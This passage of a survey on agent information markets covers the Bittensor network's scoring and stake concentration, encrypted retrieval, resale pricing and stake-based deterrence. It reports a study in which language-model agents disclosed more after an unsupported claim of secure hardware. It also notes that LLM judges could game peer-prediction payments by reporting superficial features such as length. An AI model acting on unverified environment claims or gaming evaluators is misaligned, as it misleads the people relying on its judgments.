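With p = 0.5 and C = 100 tokens, the limit is 100 tokens when one provider could steal the secret alone and 2,100 when three would have to collude. The paper derives the formula for this limit using pᵏ as the chance of detection, but the formula follows only if that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that someone notices at least one of k independent breaches. The paper also assumes that somebody can impose the penalty.

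Secure hardware helps only if the seller's agent is willing to use it. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models answer a buyer's questions about an invention. They varied the information each model had about its surroundings, and another model scored how much each one disclosed, from 0 to 1. The average scores come from 2,000 runs.

| What the seller's agent was told | Average disclosure |
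|---|---|
| It is not in secure hardware | 0.303 |
| It is in secure hardware, with no proof | 0.445 |
| It is in secure hardware, and the attestation passes | 0.468 |
| It is in secure hardware, but the attestation fails | 0.091 |

An unsupported claim in the prompt raised disclosure much more than the proof did. All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation than after the claim alone. When the attestation passed, seven disclosed more and three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.24 to 0.64, for example, while GPT-4o fell from 0.75 to 0.22. The experiment used no secure hardware and the attestation results were invented, so it measures only how models react to such statements. Still, it suggests that some agents would withhold information even when it was safe to share.

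### Letting the inspector buy more information

A buyer that reads an offer can still lack the context to judge it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, show that inspection can even reward a seller for leaving context out. In the delivery robot example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a bridge is closed. A seller knows that police cars are parked beside it, which alone would raise the probability to 40%. The seller also knows that the police are there for a parade, and both facts together would raise the probability only to 20%.

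If the buyer values information by how much it expects its forecast to improve under the logarithmic score, the police cars alone are worth 0.311. With the parade included, the information is worth only 0.044. The seller therefore earns seven times as much by leaving out the parade, although everything it says is true. (The paper gives the two gains as ln 4 and ln 2, which are the improvements when the bridge turns out to be closed. The figures here average over both outcomes, following the paper's own definition.)

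Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting the inspecting model post a new request to the market before it decides, in effect asking for anything that would help it judge the offer about the police cars. Another seller can then offer the fact about the parade. A second model inspects that offer and may request information about it in turn, down to a fixed depth. The models decide on the deepest offers first and pass everything they buy up to the model making the original decision.

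The buyer must keep all the information it buys. In the paper's example, the buyer chooses between unhealthy rice, toxic raw legumes, and boiled legumes, which are the best option. One offer contains the fact that legumes are toxic, and a deeper one contains the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer used the deeper fact only to judge the first offer and then forgot it, the buyer would choose rice.

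By the main theorem, a buyer that hasn't yet seen the offers can expect to do at least as well with the recursive procedure, after subtracting what it pays, as with any other procedure that requires it to pay for information before using it in a decision. The buyer may still miss the best possible result given everything on offer, because with hindsight it would have been better off making the same choice without paying for the information that led to it.

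The proof assumes that all agents start from the same beliefs and that the inspector is a perfect Bayesian reasoner, meaning it updates its probabilities correctly on everything it reads. A language model may not satisfy either assumption. The proof also takes the sellers' offers as given, so it doesn't show that someone will supply the missing context. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a working server for such a market, but they don't report whether it leads to better decisions.

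In another proposed version, meant for training AI models, copies of a model take turns adding information. An evaluator rewards each copy for how much its contribution improved the decision, judged by what the evaluator knows at the end. This discourages claims that a later copy can easily refute, but it can also discourage good ones. If a misleading objection is cheap to make but would cost 100 to answer, a copy that knows the correct claim may do better to say nothing.

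### Ranking documents without reading them

Encryption can let a buyer compare documents without its agent reading them. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (Yao, Barahimi and Ravi, 2026) describes a protocol for this. It uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, and a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the document that changes if the document changes.

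1. Encryption. The buyer and each seller create keys that can decrypt a document only when used together. The buyer sends its query, and each seller returns an encrypted document.
2. Ranking. The buyer calculates each document's relevance score and hash while the document is still encrypted.
3. Release of scores. The seller decrypts the results with the buyer's help and checks that they don't reveal the document. It then helps the buyer decrypt them, and the buyer picks the best document.
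4. Proof. The seller encrypts the chosen document with a new key and sends it to the buyer, along with a hash of the key. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the key will unlock a document with the right hash but reveals neither the key nor the document.
5. Payment. The buyer locks its payment in a smart contract, which will pay the seller for publishing the key before a deadline. Once the seller does so, the buyer reads the key from the ledger and unlocks the document. If the seller misses the deadline, the buyer gets its money back.

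The security analysis allows for cheating by either side, but assumes that the participants don't collude, the encryption is sound and the blockchain enforces the contract. The seller's check in step 3 is particularly important because a dishonest buyer could calculate part of the document instead of a score. Yao and colleagues don't explain how the seller would recognise this. In their detailed listing, the seller sends its part of the decryption before making the check, which would make the check useless.

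The proof guarantees that the buyer receives the document it ranked, and the contract ensures that the seller gets paid, but neither shows that the document is true. A seller could write a false report about Mill Lane that matches the query perfectly, deliver it and collect the payment. Preventing this requires a separate check against later evidence, perhaps backed by a deposit.

Measurements by Yao and colleagues suggest that their design is impractical for documents of ordinary length, though they call it practical. For 32 bytes, about six English words, the ranking stage took around 106 seconds, including 87 for calculating the hash. The time grew roughly in proportion to length, so a page of 3,200 bytes would take about three hours. The tests used random data of between 2 and 32 bytes and a very simple relevance score, so they don't measure how well the protocol finds useful documents.

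Creating the zero-knowledge proof took seconds, after a one-off setup that can take hours for larger documents. Locking and collecting a payment together cost about 7 US cents at the transaction prices the researchers assumed, but those prices can rise steeply when the network is busy. On a public test network, locking took about 14 seconds on average and collecting about 11, which might be too slow for a robot deciding which road to take.

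### How resale lowers the price

Once a buyer owns a piece of information, it can sell copies. Ali and colleagues studied how resale affects prices in a model where one seller holds information worth 1 to each of two buyers. Pairs of agents meet at random times and split the gains from any trade equally. If buyers can't resell, each pays 0.5 and the seller earns 1.

If resale is allowed, the first buyer can compete with the original seller as soon as it has paid. The second buyer can turn down one seller and wait to meet the other, while a seller that waits risks losing the sale. If m measures how often each pair meets relative to how impatient the agents are, the second buyer's price simplifies to 1/(m + 2), which is 0.083 when m is 10 and about 0.01 when m is 100.

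Both buyers would therefore rather buy second, which pushes the first price towards zero as well. The seller can avoid this by refusing to sell to one buyer until the other has bought. The buyer who must go first then has no cheaper copy to wait for and pays 0.5. Ali and colleagues prove that the seller can't do better than this when agents meet very frequently and their behaviour depends only on who currently has the information. However many buyers there are, the seller earns at most its share of what the information is worth to one of them.

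Resale weakens the motive to gather information. Suppose that 20 robots would each gain 1 token from knowing whether Mill Lane is open, and that checking costs 2 tokens. The check is worth 20 tokens to the group, and a seller protected from resale would earn 10. With resale, the seller earns only 0.5, so it doesn't check.

The model leaves out losses buyers suffer when others learn the same thing. A delivery firm that benefits when its rivals get stuck behind the tree has a reason not to resell the report. If the firm keeps the report to itself, the original seller would benefit.

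Ali and colleagues also found a way for the seller to use resale to its advantage. With two buyers, the seller asks one to pay 0.5 in advance, then sells the information to the other for 0.5. The buyer that prepaid can then get it for almost nothing. Prepaying is worthwhile because a buyer that doesn't prepay must pay the full price. With more buyers, the seller collects advance payments from all but one and earns as much as if resale were impossible.

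The scheme only works if buyers can see how many others have prepaid, which a public ledger could show. Buyers also have to know what the information is worth before reading it, so the scheme doesn't solve Arrow's paradox. And the seller has to hold back the information while it collects the payments, so the information may go out of date, for example if a road crew clears the tree in the meantime.

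### Can erasure or encryption prevent resale?

The Information Bazaar erases the passages that a buyer rejects but gives the purchased ones to the buyer's owner, who can copy them. The design of Stephenson and colleagues also releases the information after a deal. The encrypted protocol leaves the buyer with a readable document and makes the key public, so anyone who obtains the encrypted copy can read it too. A smart contract could include a penalty for resale, but Ali and colleagues point out that it can't detect a sale made elsewhere.

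But erasure can stop the original seller from competing with its buyer. Schlegel and Sun suggest that a buyer could require the seller to forget the information. In the two-buyer example, only the first buyer could then sell to the second, and it could expect to earn 0.5 from that sale. The information would then be worth a total of 1.5 to the first buyer, so an equal split would give the original seller 0.75. This works only if the seller has no hidden copy and can't easily gather the information again. The red robot, for example, could forget about the tree but see it again on its next trip.

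Schlegel and Sun also discuss one-time use, in which the information never leaves the secure hardware. The blue robot's route planner would read the report there and output only a route. This could keep the robot from reselling a detailed traffic map, because a single route reveals little of the map. It wouldn't keep the news about Mill Lane secret, since anyone who sees the robot take the longer road can guess why.

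## How does a network pay for model outputs without a central judge?

In the markets described so far, buyers pay for information out of their own balances. A network can instead issue new tokens and divide them among the participants whose outputs were useful, but then someone has to decide how useful each output was. If the output is a report about Mill Lane, the next robot to pass can check it. But often nothing that happens later shows whether a summary or a translation was good. One company could judge every output, but it would then control who gets paid. The public network Bittensor has its participants score one another.

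### The original BitTensor design

Rao, Steeves and colleagues (2021), in *BitTensor*, proposed a network of models, called peers, that use one another's outputs as inputs. Each peer has its own data and its own loss, a number that measures its prediction errors. It repeats these steps:

1. Query. The peer sends a batch of its training examples to some of the others.
2. Response. They return their outputs as lists of numbers in a common format.
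3. Training. The peer combines these outputs, makes its own predictions and adjusts its network to reduce its loss.
4. Scoring. It estimates how much each of the others helped.
5. Posting. It posts its scores to the ledger, which issues new stake to the peers with the highest scores.

Ideally, the score in step 4 is the amount by which the loss would rise without that peer, much like a leave-one-out payment. Rao and colleagues estimate this from the shape of the loss function. Once training has settled at a minimum, the slope there is zero, so a small change in the inputs raises the loss by about

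½ × ΔFᵀ H ΔF

where ΔF is the change in the inputs when one peer's output drops to zero, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves. If the output is a single number, 0.5, and the curvature is 4, losing that peer costs ½ × 0.5 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and removing a whole peer may be a large change. It also assumes that the receiver doesn't adapt. If a receiver averages two identical outputs, each peer scores a quarter of what one alone would score, whereas a true leave-one-out payment would be zero. For large models, H is too big to calculate, so Rao and colleagues suggest using the weights that each receiver learns for mixing its inputs.

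The ledger combines the scores in proportion to stake. If w_ij is the score that peer i gives peer j, and s_i is peer i's stake, then peer j's rank is

r_j = Σ_i w_ij × s_i

and its stake grows to

s_j + τ × (r_j / total rank) × total stake

where τ is the growth rate of the total stake. Here is an example with three peers and τ = 0.1, so the ledger issues 10 new tokens:

| Peer | Stake | Its score for A | Its score for B | Its score for C | Its rank | New stake |
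|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | – | 0.6 | 0.4 | 25 | 2.5 |
| B | 30 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 40 | 4.0 |
| C | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 35 | 3.5 |

B's rank is 0.6 × 50 + 0.5 × 20 = 40. B does best mainly because A, the peer with the most stake, scored it highly.

C can earn more by lying. If it gives its whole score to itself, its rank rises from 35 to 55 and it receives 5.5 tokens instead of 3.5. Nobody can prove that this score is false, because only C can see how its network used the other peers' outputs.

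As a partial remedy, Rao and colleagues have each peer respond sooner to participants that score it highly. A peer that needs good inputs then has a reason to give its suppliers high scores. In a simulation, the more peers valued a lower loss relative to new tokens, the closer the resulting ranking came to the ideal one. The simulation used randomly generated loss functions, not trained models. The remedy has no effect on participants who want tokens but have no use for others' outputs.

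### Collusion and the 51% problem

Such participants can form a group whose members score one another highly and ignore everyone else. To counter this, Rao and colleagues multiply each peer's rank by its trust, which depends on how much of the total stake belongs to peers that score it, directly or through others. In their simulation, the formula is

trust = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (share − 0.5)))

where share is the fraction of stake that trusts the peer. Trust is 0.5 at a share of 50%, 0.88 at 70% and 0.12 at 30%.

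The simulation has an honest group with 51% of the stake and a colluding group with 49%. Each gives all its scores to its own members, so its rank equals its stake. Trust is 0.525 for the honest group and 0.475 for the colluders, who therefore receive 46.5% of the new stake in the first block, a little less than their share. This lowers their trust for the next block, and the gap widens:

| Blocks completed | Colluders' share of total stake |
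|---|---|
| 0 | 49% |
| 1 | 48.8% |
| 11 | 41.1% |
| 91 | 0.028% |
| 100 | 0.012% |

The trust term protects whichever group has the majority, regardless of honesty or the quality of anyone's outputs. If the colluding group starts with 51%, it reduces the honest group to 0.012% in the same 100 blocks.

The colluders don't lose any tokens either. The total stake grows by 10% per block, or almost 14,000-fold over 100 blocks, and the colluders' holding more than triples. Their share shrinks only because the other group's holding grows much faster. If the total grew by 10% a year, the same decline would take a century. A currency with a capped supply, like the deployed network's, can't dilute anyone at the simulated rate for long.

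The simulation also assumes that all honest peers belong to one connected group. If they instead formed two unconnected groups with 30% of the stake each, against colluders with 40%, the same formula would give the colluders 60% of the new stake. Rao and colleagues propose that the ledger gradually reduce the influence of stake that isn't connected to the majority, but they expect this to favour the dominant group, which in this example could be the colluders.

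### Checking outputs against something outside the network

A network can avoid voting on the quality of outputs if it has other evidence to judge them by. *Distributed creation of Machine learning agents for Blockchain analysis* (Besarabov and Kolev, 2019) proposes a tournament-based design called ScyNet. Participants train agents for one kind of prediction and pay a fee to enter them in a tournament. For tasks such as forecasting prices or the weather, the agents submit encrypted predictions at fixed times and publish the decryption keys afterwards, so nobody can copy a rival in time. Every computer in the network then compares the predictions with what happened.

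The entry fees form the prize, which the three best agents split 3:2:1. If 30 agents each paid 2 tokens, the winners would get 30, 20 and 10 tokens. Agents can also sell their predictions to one another, so an agent may combine the outputs of several others, as in BitTensor.

For tasks such as speech recognition, there is no later event to check a model's output against. ScyNet instead picks "challengers" at random, with odds that rise with their stake, to supply test questions and answers in return for a third of the prize. A challenger could submit wrong answers or pass the right ones to a competitor it favours. To limit this, ScyNet caps each challenger at 10% of the challengers' combined voting power and averages each agent's results over all the test sets. Besarabov and Kolev acknowledge that enough dishonest challengers could still distort the ranking. They had not yet built the network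 when they published the plan.

*PoGO* (Orlicki, 2025) takes a similar approach to training. A participant must show that its update lowers a model's loss on a known dataset, and others check the claim on a random sample. Orlicki argues that this evidence is harder to manipulate than peers' feedback. However, the method needs a task with a public loss, and participants still vote on whether each update passed, with approval requiring two thirds of the stake.

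### Peer prediction

When there is no outside check, peer prediction pays each judge according to how its reports relate statistically to other judges' reports. Judges paid only for agreement could call everything good and always agree. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) describes a common solution for judges who rate many items. The solution pays them for agreeing about the same item and subtracts their rate of agreement about different items.

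Suppose two judges rate many summaries, half of them good and half bad. Each judge recognises the quality correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Half the summaries are long, regardless of quality.

| What both judges report | Agreement on the same summary | Agreement on different summaries | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their honest opinion | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| "Good" every time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
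| The result of a coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The opposite of their opinion | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| "Good" if the summary is long | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The second and third rows are uninformative equilibria. If one judge ignores the summaries, the other can't gain by reading them. The original form of peer prediction, which used a single item, was more vulnerable to such behaviour. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) reports that this form had dishonest equilibria that often paid more than honesty. The single-item form also required the operator to know in advance how the judges' opinions were correlated.

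Comparing many items helps with both problems. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) presents a method for more than two possible ratings in which no equilibrium pays more than honest reporting, and any strategy that ignores the evidence pays strictly less. A version that learns the correlations from the reports themselves comes close to this guarantee. The items must be similar enough that nobody can tell them apart before examining them. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) describes this as a stronger assumption than single-item methods need.

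Judges still earn no more by reporting honestly than by both swapping "good" and "bad". Kong and Schoenebeck prove that this is unavoidable for a large class of mechanisms that don't know the correlations in advance. The last row of the table is more worrying in practice, because the guarantees assume that each judge has only one piece of evidence about each item. If both judges can also see a superficial feature such as length, they earn more by reporting that feature instead. Two language models that both prefer long answers might do this without coordinating.

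### How Yuma Consensus works

The deployed Bittensor network kept stake-weighted scoring but split the participants into miners, which produce outputs, and validators, which score them. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) describe the network as a collection of subnets, each a separate market for one kind of work, such as translation or file storage. A subnet's creator defines the task and how validators should test the miners' work.

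Some subnets have an outside check. BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* describes one called Synthdata, where miners generate thousands of possible price paths and validators later assess how well these captured the uncertainty. Whatever the task, the network combines the validators' scores by a rule called Yuma Consensus. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, a guide last updated in August 2026, gives the formulas. The network applies them in each subnet about every 72 minutes:

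1. Scores. Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the miners.
2. Benchmark. For each miner, the program finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake have given or exceeded. This is the stake-weighted median.
3. Clipping. The program lowers every score above the benchmark to the benchmark.
4. Miners' payments. It multiplies the clipped scores by the validators' stakes, adds them up for each miner and pays the miners in proportion.
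5. Validators' payments. It pays validators according to how much of the miners' clipped scores came from them.

The network pays in newly issued tokens, called emissions. Miners get 41% of them, the subnet's owner gets 18%, and validators share the remaining 41% with delegators, who lend their stake to a validator in return for part of its earnings.

Suppose validators A and B score two useful miners, X and Y, while validator C gives its whole score to Z, a miner it owns that does no useful work.

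| Miner | Score from A (40% of stake) | Score from B (35%) | Score from C (25%) | Benchmark | Share without clipping | Share with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 41.5% | 55.6% |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 33.5% | 44.4% |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 0% |

Clipping removes Z's entire payment because only a quarter of the stake supports Z. If C held 51% of the stake, the benchmarks for X and Y would fall to 0, the benchmark for Z would rise to 1, and Z would receive everything. Whoever controls a majority of the stake can therefore take all of the miners' payments in a single round.

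For step 5, the program calculates a "bond" between each validator i and miner j,

bond = (stake of i × clipped score from i to j) / (the same product summed over all validators)

and pays the validator the sum of its bonds, each multiplied by that miner's share of the payments. In the example, A gets 53.3% of the validators' payments, B gets 46.7% and C gets nothing. (This assumes the strictest setting, which ignores any score above the benchmark. The network also averages bonds over time.)

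On its website, Bittensor calls the penalty slashing, but under the published formulas C loses future earnings and keeps its deposit. Clipping corrects only scores that are too high. If C gives a good miner a score of zero, the miner earns less, and C's only penalty is that it gets no bond to that miner.

### Why validators copy one another

The rule pays validators for being close to the median, and the scores are public, so a validator can copy them instead of testing any miners. Copying can pay better than honest work. Suppose three validators with equal stakes score two equally good miners. One gives 0.6 and 0.4, another 0.5 and 0.5, and the third 0.4 and 0.6. The median is 0.5 for both miners, so the program clips the two scores of 0.6 to 0.5. The validator whose scores match the median gets 35.7% of the validators' payments, and the other two get 32.1% each.

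Validators that copy others' weights can aim for the consensus every time, while honest validators sometimes miss it. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the organisation behind Bittensor, shows under simplifying assumptions that matching the consensus maximises a validator's payment in a single round. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large copiers used this strategy and earned more per staked token than honest validators.

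A copier's higher earnings attract delegators, whose stake increases its influence on the median. New validators have another reason to copy. Taostats' *Weight Copying* notes that miners in some subnets ignore requests from validators with little stake, so a newcomer may be unable to test them properly until its returns are good enough to attract delegators. If most validators copy, the few that still test miners become the central judge the network was supposed to avoid.

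The main countermeasure is to hide the scores until they are out of date. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* describes the current version, which encrypts each validator's scores and decrypts them automatically after a set number of rounds. In earlier versions, validators revealed their own scores, so they could look at the others' first and withhold their own if revealing them would reduce their earnings.

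*Weight Copying in Bittensor* tested the idea on past scores from 30 subnets. The researchers added an artificial validator with 5% of the stake that always copied the latest visible consensus, and varied the delay up to about a day. In 20 subnets, the copier earned less per token than the median validator once the delay was long enough, which took between 1.2 and 22.8 hours. In the other 10, no delay they tried was long enough.

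Even where the delay worked, it didn't make copying unprofitable. A validator kept 18% of its delegators' earnings by default, so the researchers calculated that a copier would do better to delegate its own stake only if its earnings fell to 82% of the median, which didn't happen in any subnet. In five subnets, the copier still earned about 95% of the median, without the cost of testing anyone.

A delay is useless if miners' quality hardly changes, because old scores are then still accurate. It also slows the recognition of new miners, and the network may remove a newcomer before its scores become visible unless the subnet's owner extends the newcomer's protection period. In August 2026, the feature was still off by default, and each subnet's owner had to enable it.

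The working paper suggests two other approaches. One is to mix in test outputs of known quality. If a fraction p of the outputs are tests, making the penalty for failing one proportional to 1/p keeps the expected penalty for dishonest scoring the same however rare the tests are. The other is peer prediction, for subnets where nobody can establish the true quality. The paper cautions that the same validators meet round after round and divide a fixed amount worth millions of dollars a month, unlike in the settings researchers designed these methods for.

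A newer version of the scoring rule rewards validators for recognising good miners before others do, which copiers can't do. According to Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus 3 (YC3) Migration Guide*, this reward also requires an optional setting called Liquid Alpha. The staking firm TrustedStake claims in TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* that copiers no longer earn noticeably more than other validators. The firm sells a staking service that avoids copiers, so it has an interest in telling customers they lose nothing by using it.

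### What the ledger shows up to February 2025

Lui and Sun analysed 6,664,830 daily records of stakes, rewards and scores for 121,567 wallets, or accounts, in all 64 subnets from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. The richest 1% held less than half the stake in only three subnets.

In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held 51% of the stake, enough to control the median. In subnets with a few hundred to a few thousand wallets, it typically took 1% to 2% of wallets to reach that share. Stake was less concentrated in larger and older subnets, although a few wallets still dominated some of the largest.

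These percentages understate the majority coalitions' share of validators, because Lui and Sun also counted the wallets of miners, who don't vote and have little need for stake. According to documentation from July 2025, Bittensor allows at most 64 validators to submit scores in each subnet. In a subnet with 1,000 wallets and 64 voting validators, 1% of wallets would be 10 wallets, or about one validator in six, which is still a small group.

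One person may also control several wallets, which would make control more concentrated than it appears from the number of wallets. But a validator's stake may include tokens from many delegators, who can move them elsewhere if the validator misbehaves.

Lui and Sun also measured how rewards correlated with stake and with what they call performance. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

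| Correlation between | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Performance and reward | about 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | about 0 |

The study concludes that the network pays mainly for stake and only weakly for quality, but its data don't establish this because it has no independent measure of whether any output was good. It measures a validator's performance by how closely its scores match the median, so a validator that copied the median perfectly would perform very well. It measures a miner's performance by a trust score that reflects how far validators agree about the miner, so a useless miner that every validator overrated would count as a high performer.

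Validators with larger stakes earn larger rewards because the payment formula ties rewards to stake. Earnings per staked token would be a better test of whether careful validators earn more. For miners, the formula in Lui and Sun's appendix doesn't include stake. Successful miners may keep some of the tokens they earn, in which case higher rewards lead to larger stakes rather than the reverse.

Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised-AI company, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison. The figures on concentration are stronger evidence than the conclusions about quality because they come from public records that others can check.

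### Would a cap on stake help?

Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's voting power to make a majority harder to assemble. Any stake above the 88th percentile would count as a stake at that percentile. When they applied this rule to past balances, the typical share of wallets needed for a majority rose from 1–2% to about 20%.

But past balances can't show how large holders would respond to the cap. A holder could get around it by splitting its tokens among several wallets that pass as separate participants (Sybil identities). In a subnet with 64 voting validators, where one holds 150,000 tokens and the other 63 hold 2,000 each, the cap is 2,000 tokens.

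| Large holder's choice | Its share of the vote |
|---|---|
| One wallet, no cap | 54% |
| One wallet, with the cap | 1.6% |
| 50 wallets of 3,000 tokens, with the cap | 84% |

After the split, most voting wallets hold 3,000 tokens, so the 88th percentile rises to 3,000 and the cap no longer reduces anyone's vote. The large holder ends up above its original 54% because only the 64 largest validators can vote, and its new wallets push out 49 of the others. It could split its tokens this way without a cap, but the cap gives it a much stronger reason to do so. Each of its wallets easily meets the minimum stake of 1,000 in Bittensor's 2025 documentation.

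Lui and Sun also tested gentler rules that count the logarithm of a stake, or a power of it such as the square root. These rules reward splitting a stake across wallets even more directly. Under a square-root rule, 10,000 tokens count as 100 in one wallet but as 1,000 when split evenly across 100 wallets. If votes are proportional to stake, splitting doesn't change a holder's total, which is a good reason to use that rule despite the concentration it allows. A cap would work only if the network could tell which wallets belong to the same party.

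### Changes since February 2025

Lui and Sun's data end the day before a major upgrade called Dynamic TAO. Previously, the 64 largest validators in the network decided how to divide new TAO, Bittensor's main token, among the subnets. The upgrade replaced their decision with a valuation based on how much participants stake in each subnet. Each subnet now also has its own token, called alpha. According to the July 2025 documentation, a validator's voting power in a subnet is

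alpha stake + 0.18 × TAO stake

so 2,000 alpha and 5,000 TAO give it 2,900 votes. Someone seeking a majority in one subnet can therefore concentrate on buying that subnet's token, which may be cheap if the subnet is small.

The rule for dividing TAO among subnets has changed again since then. BTC-ECHO reports that a subnet now receives new TAO only if more money flows into it than out. In December 2025, the network halved its daily emissions from 7,200 to 3,600 TAO. The number of subnets doubled to 128 during 2025. xTAO (2026), a company that runs a validator, says an upgrade in May 2026 raised the limit to 256 and directed a larger share of TAO to the best-performing subnets.

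Within each subnet, the rule for scoring miners is largely the same. The August 2026 guide still sets the benchmark at half the stake by default, so a majority can decide every payment. Lui and Sun expected the 2025 upgrade to affect concentration considerably and left measuring the effect to future research. BTC-ECHO reports that emissions have become concentrated in a few leading subnets, but this doesn't show who holds the stake inside them. The figure of 90% for the richest 1% of wallets may now be much too high or much too low.

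Control over Bittensor also doesn't depend on stake alone. According to an October 2026 version of Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, the Rao Foundation runs the computers that add blocks to the ledger. Only a small group called the Triumvirate can upgrade the blockchain, including the program that calculates everyone's payments. In June 2026, Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves published a plan to decentralise the protocol fully by around December 2027.

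## When does a stake deter a harmful message?

In Bittensor, a validator that backs a useless miner loses future earnings but keeps its deposit. Other systems take the deposit, as in the Mill Lane example. Huang and colleagues give a formula for when the threat of losing the deposit keeps an agent honest.

### The one-round condition

Suppose an agent deposits a stake s with each message, and a detector then either flags the message or lets it pass. If the message passes, the agent gets its stake back and earns a reward b. If the detector flags it, the agent loses the stake and earns nothing. Let pH be the probability of a flag for an honest message, pD the probability for a false one, and g the extra benefit the agent gets from lying, measured in tokens. An honest agent can expect

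(1 − pH) × b − pH × s

and a lying one can expect

(1 − pD) × b − pD × s + g

Subtracting one from the other shows that honesty pays more when

g < (pD − pH) × (s + b)

A flagged agent loses its stake s and misses the reward b, so a flag leaves it s + b worse off. Lying raises the probability of a flag by pD − pH.

With s = 1, b = 0.1, pD = 0.5 and pH = 0.05, the limit is 0.45 × 1.1 = 0.495 tokens, so the stake deters a lie worth 0.4 tokens but not one worth 0.6. The red robot stakes 10 tokens and earns 2, so its limit with the same detector is 5.4 tokens.

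If the reward is always a tenth of the stake, the limit is 0.495 × s, so deterring a lie worth 5 tokens takes a stake of more than about 10.1. The stake needed depends heavily on the detector:

| Probability of flagging a lie (pD) | Stake needed to deter a lie worth 5 tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.1 |
| 0.50 | 10.1 |
| 0.20 | 30.3 |
| 0.10 | 90.9 |
| 0.05 (same as for honest messages) | No stake is enough |

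The penalty can also fail after a correct flag, for example because a transaction doesn't go through. Do, of Vietnam National University in Hanoi, calculates that if 40% of penalties fail, the minimum stake rises by a factor of about 1.67. The formula above gives the same factor, 1/0.6, which raises the stake from 10.1 to 16.8.

The condition assumes that honest and false messages earn the same reward when they pass. Huang and colleagues note that this may not hold in their system, which can share forfeited stakes among the agents that pass. A lie that gets other agents flagged then increases the liar's reward. If a false message that passes earns 0.3 instead of 0.1, the limit in the first example falls from 0.495 to 0.395. A market that pays more for alarming news has the same problem, because the higher price rewards false alarms.

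### What false flags cost honest agents

An honest agent gains tokens on average only if (1 − pH) × b is larger than pH × s, which means the false-flag rate pH must be below b / (s + b). If the reward b is a tenth of the stake s, the break-even rate is 1/11, or about 9%. An agent that stakes 1 token then gains an average of 0.045 tokens per message at a false-flag rate of 5% and loses an average of 0.01 at 10%.

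A system can deter lying and still drive out honest agents. Suppose the detector flags 90% of false messages and 20% of honest ones. The limit is then 0.77, higher than in the first example, but an honest agent loses 0.12 tokens per message on average. Lying would lose it more, but it can avoid any loss by sending nothing.

Newcomers can fail even when the average is in their favour, because a false flag early on may leave them unable to pay the next stake. An honest agent that starts with 1 token, stakes 1 token each time and earns 0.1 needs ten messages without a flag before it can survive one. At a false-flag rate of 5%, it has a 40% chance of a flag within those ten messages. Its chance of eventually running out of money is 53%, compared with 21% for an agent that starts with 2 tokens and 7% for one that starts with 3. (These figures assume that flags are independent and nobody tops up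 the balance.)

An operator could let newcomers deposit less, but this weakens the deterrent proportionally. With a stake of 0.1 and a reward of 0.01, a lie worth only 0.05 tokens is profitable. The operator could also accept messages from newcomers without a stake and give them no weight until the newcomers have built up a record. This protects both sides, but the newcomers' information goes unused until then.

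### Grounds for taking a stake

This section has so far assigned numbers to pD and pH, but in practice their values depend on what the system accepts as evidence that a message was false.

| Ground | False messages it can catch | How long the stake is locked | Who can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcome | Predictions and reports about things that someone later observes | Until the outcome is known | Whoever measures or scores the outcome |
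| Later data | Claims that later contributions contradict | Long enough for others to respond | A group that supplies much of the later data |
| Recomputed result | Wrong calculations from recorded inputs | Until someone repeats the calculation | Whoever records the inputs |
| Vote | Anything that voters can recognise as false | Until voting and any appeals end | A majority of the voters |

Only flags raised before the agent gets its stake back count towards pD. If half of all lies are eventually flagged, but four fifths of those are flagged after the stake has been returned, pD is 0.1 instead of 0.5. Deterring a lie worth 5 tokens then takes a stake of 91 tokens instead of 10.

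### Later outcomes: Numerai

Numerai runs a hedge fund that trades on stock-market predictions from outside participants. It combines the predictions according to how much each participant has staked, and it also offers tools for building AI agents that do the research. Under the current rules in Numerai's *Staking*, each stake backs one model's predictions for one round. Scoring takes 60 days, and participants can't withdraw their tokens early.

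At the end, Numerai combines the model's performance scores into one number and pays or takes that fraction of the stake. A participant that staked 10 tokens gets back 7 if the number is −0.3 and 13 if it is +0.3. For rounds from November 2026, the rules limit the number to between −1 and +2, so this participant can lose at most 10 tokens and gain at most 20.

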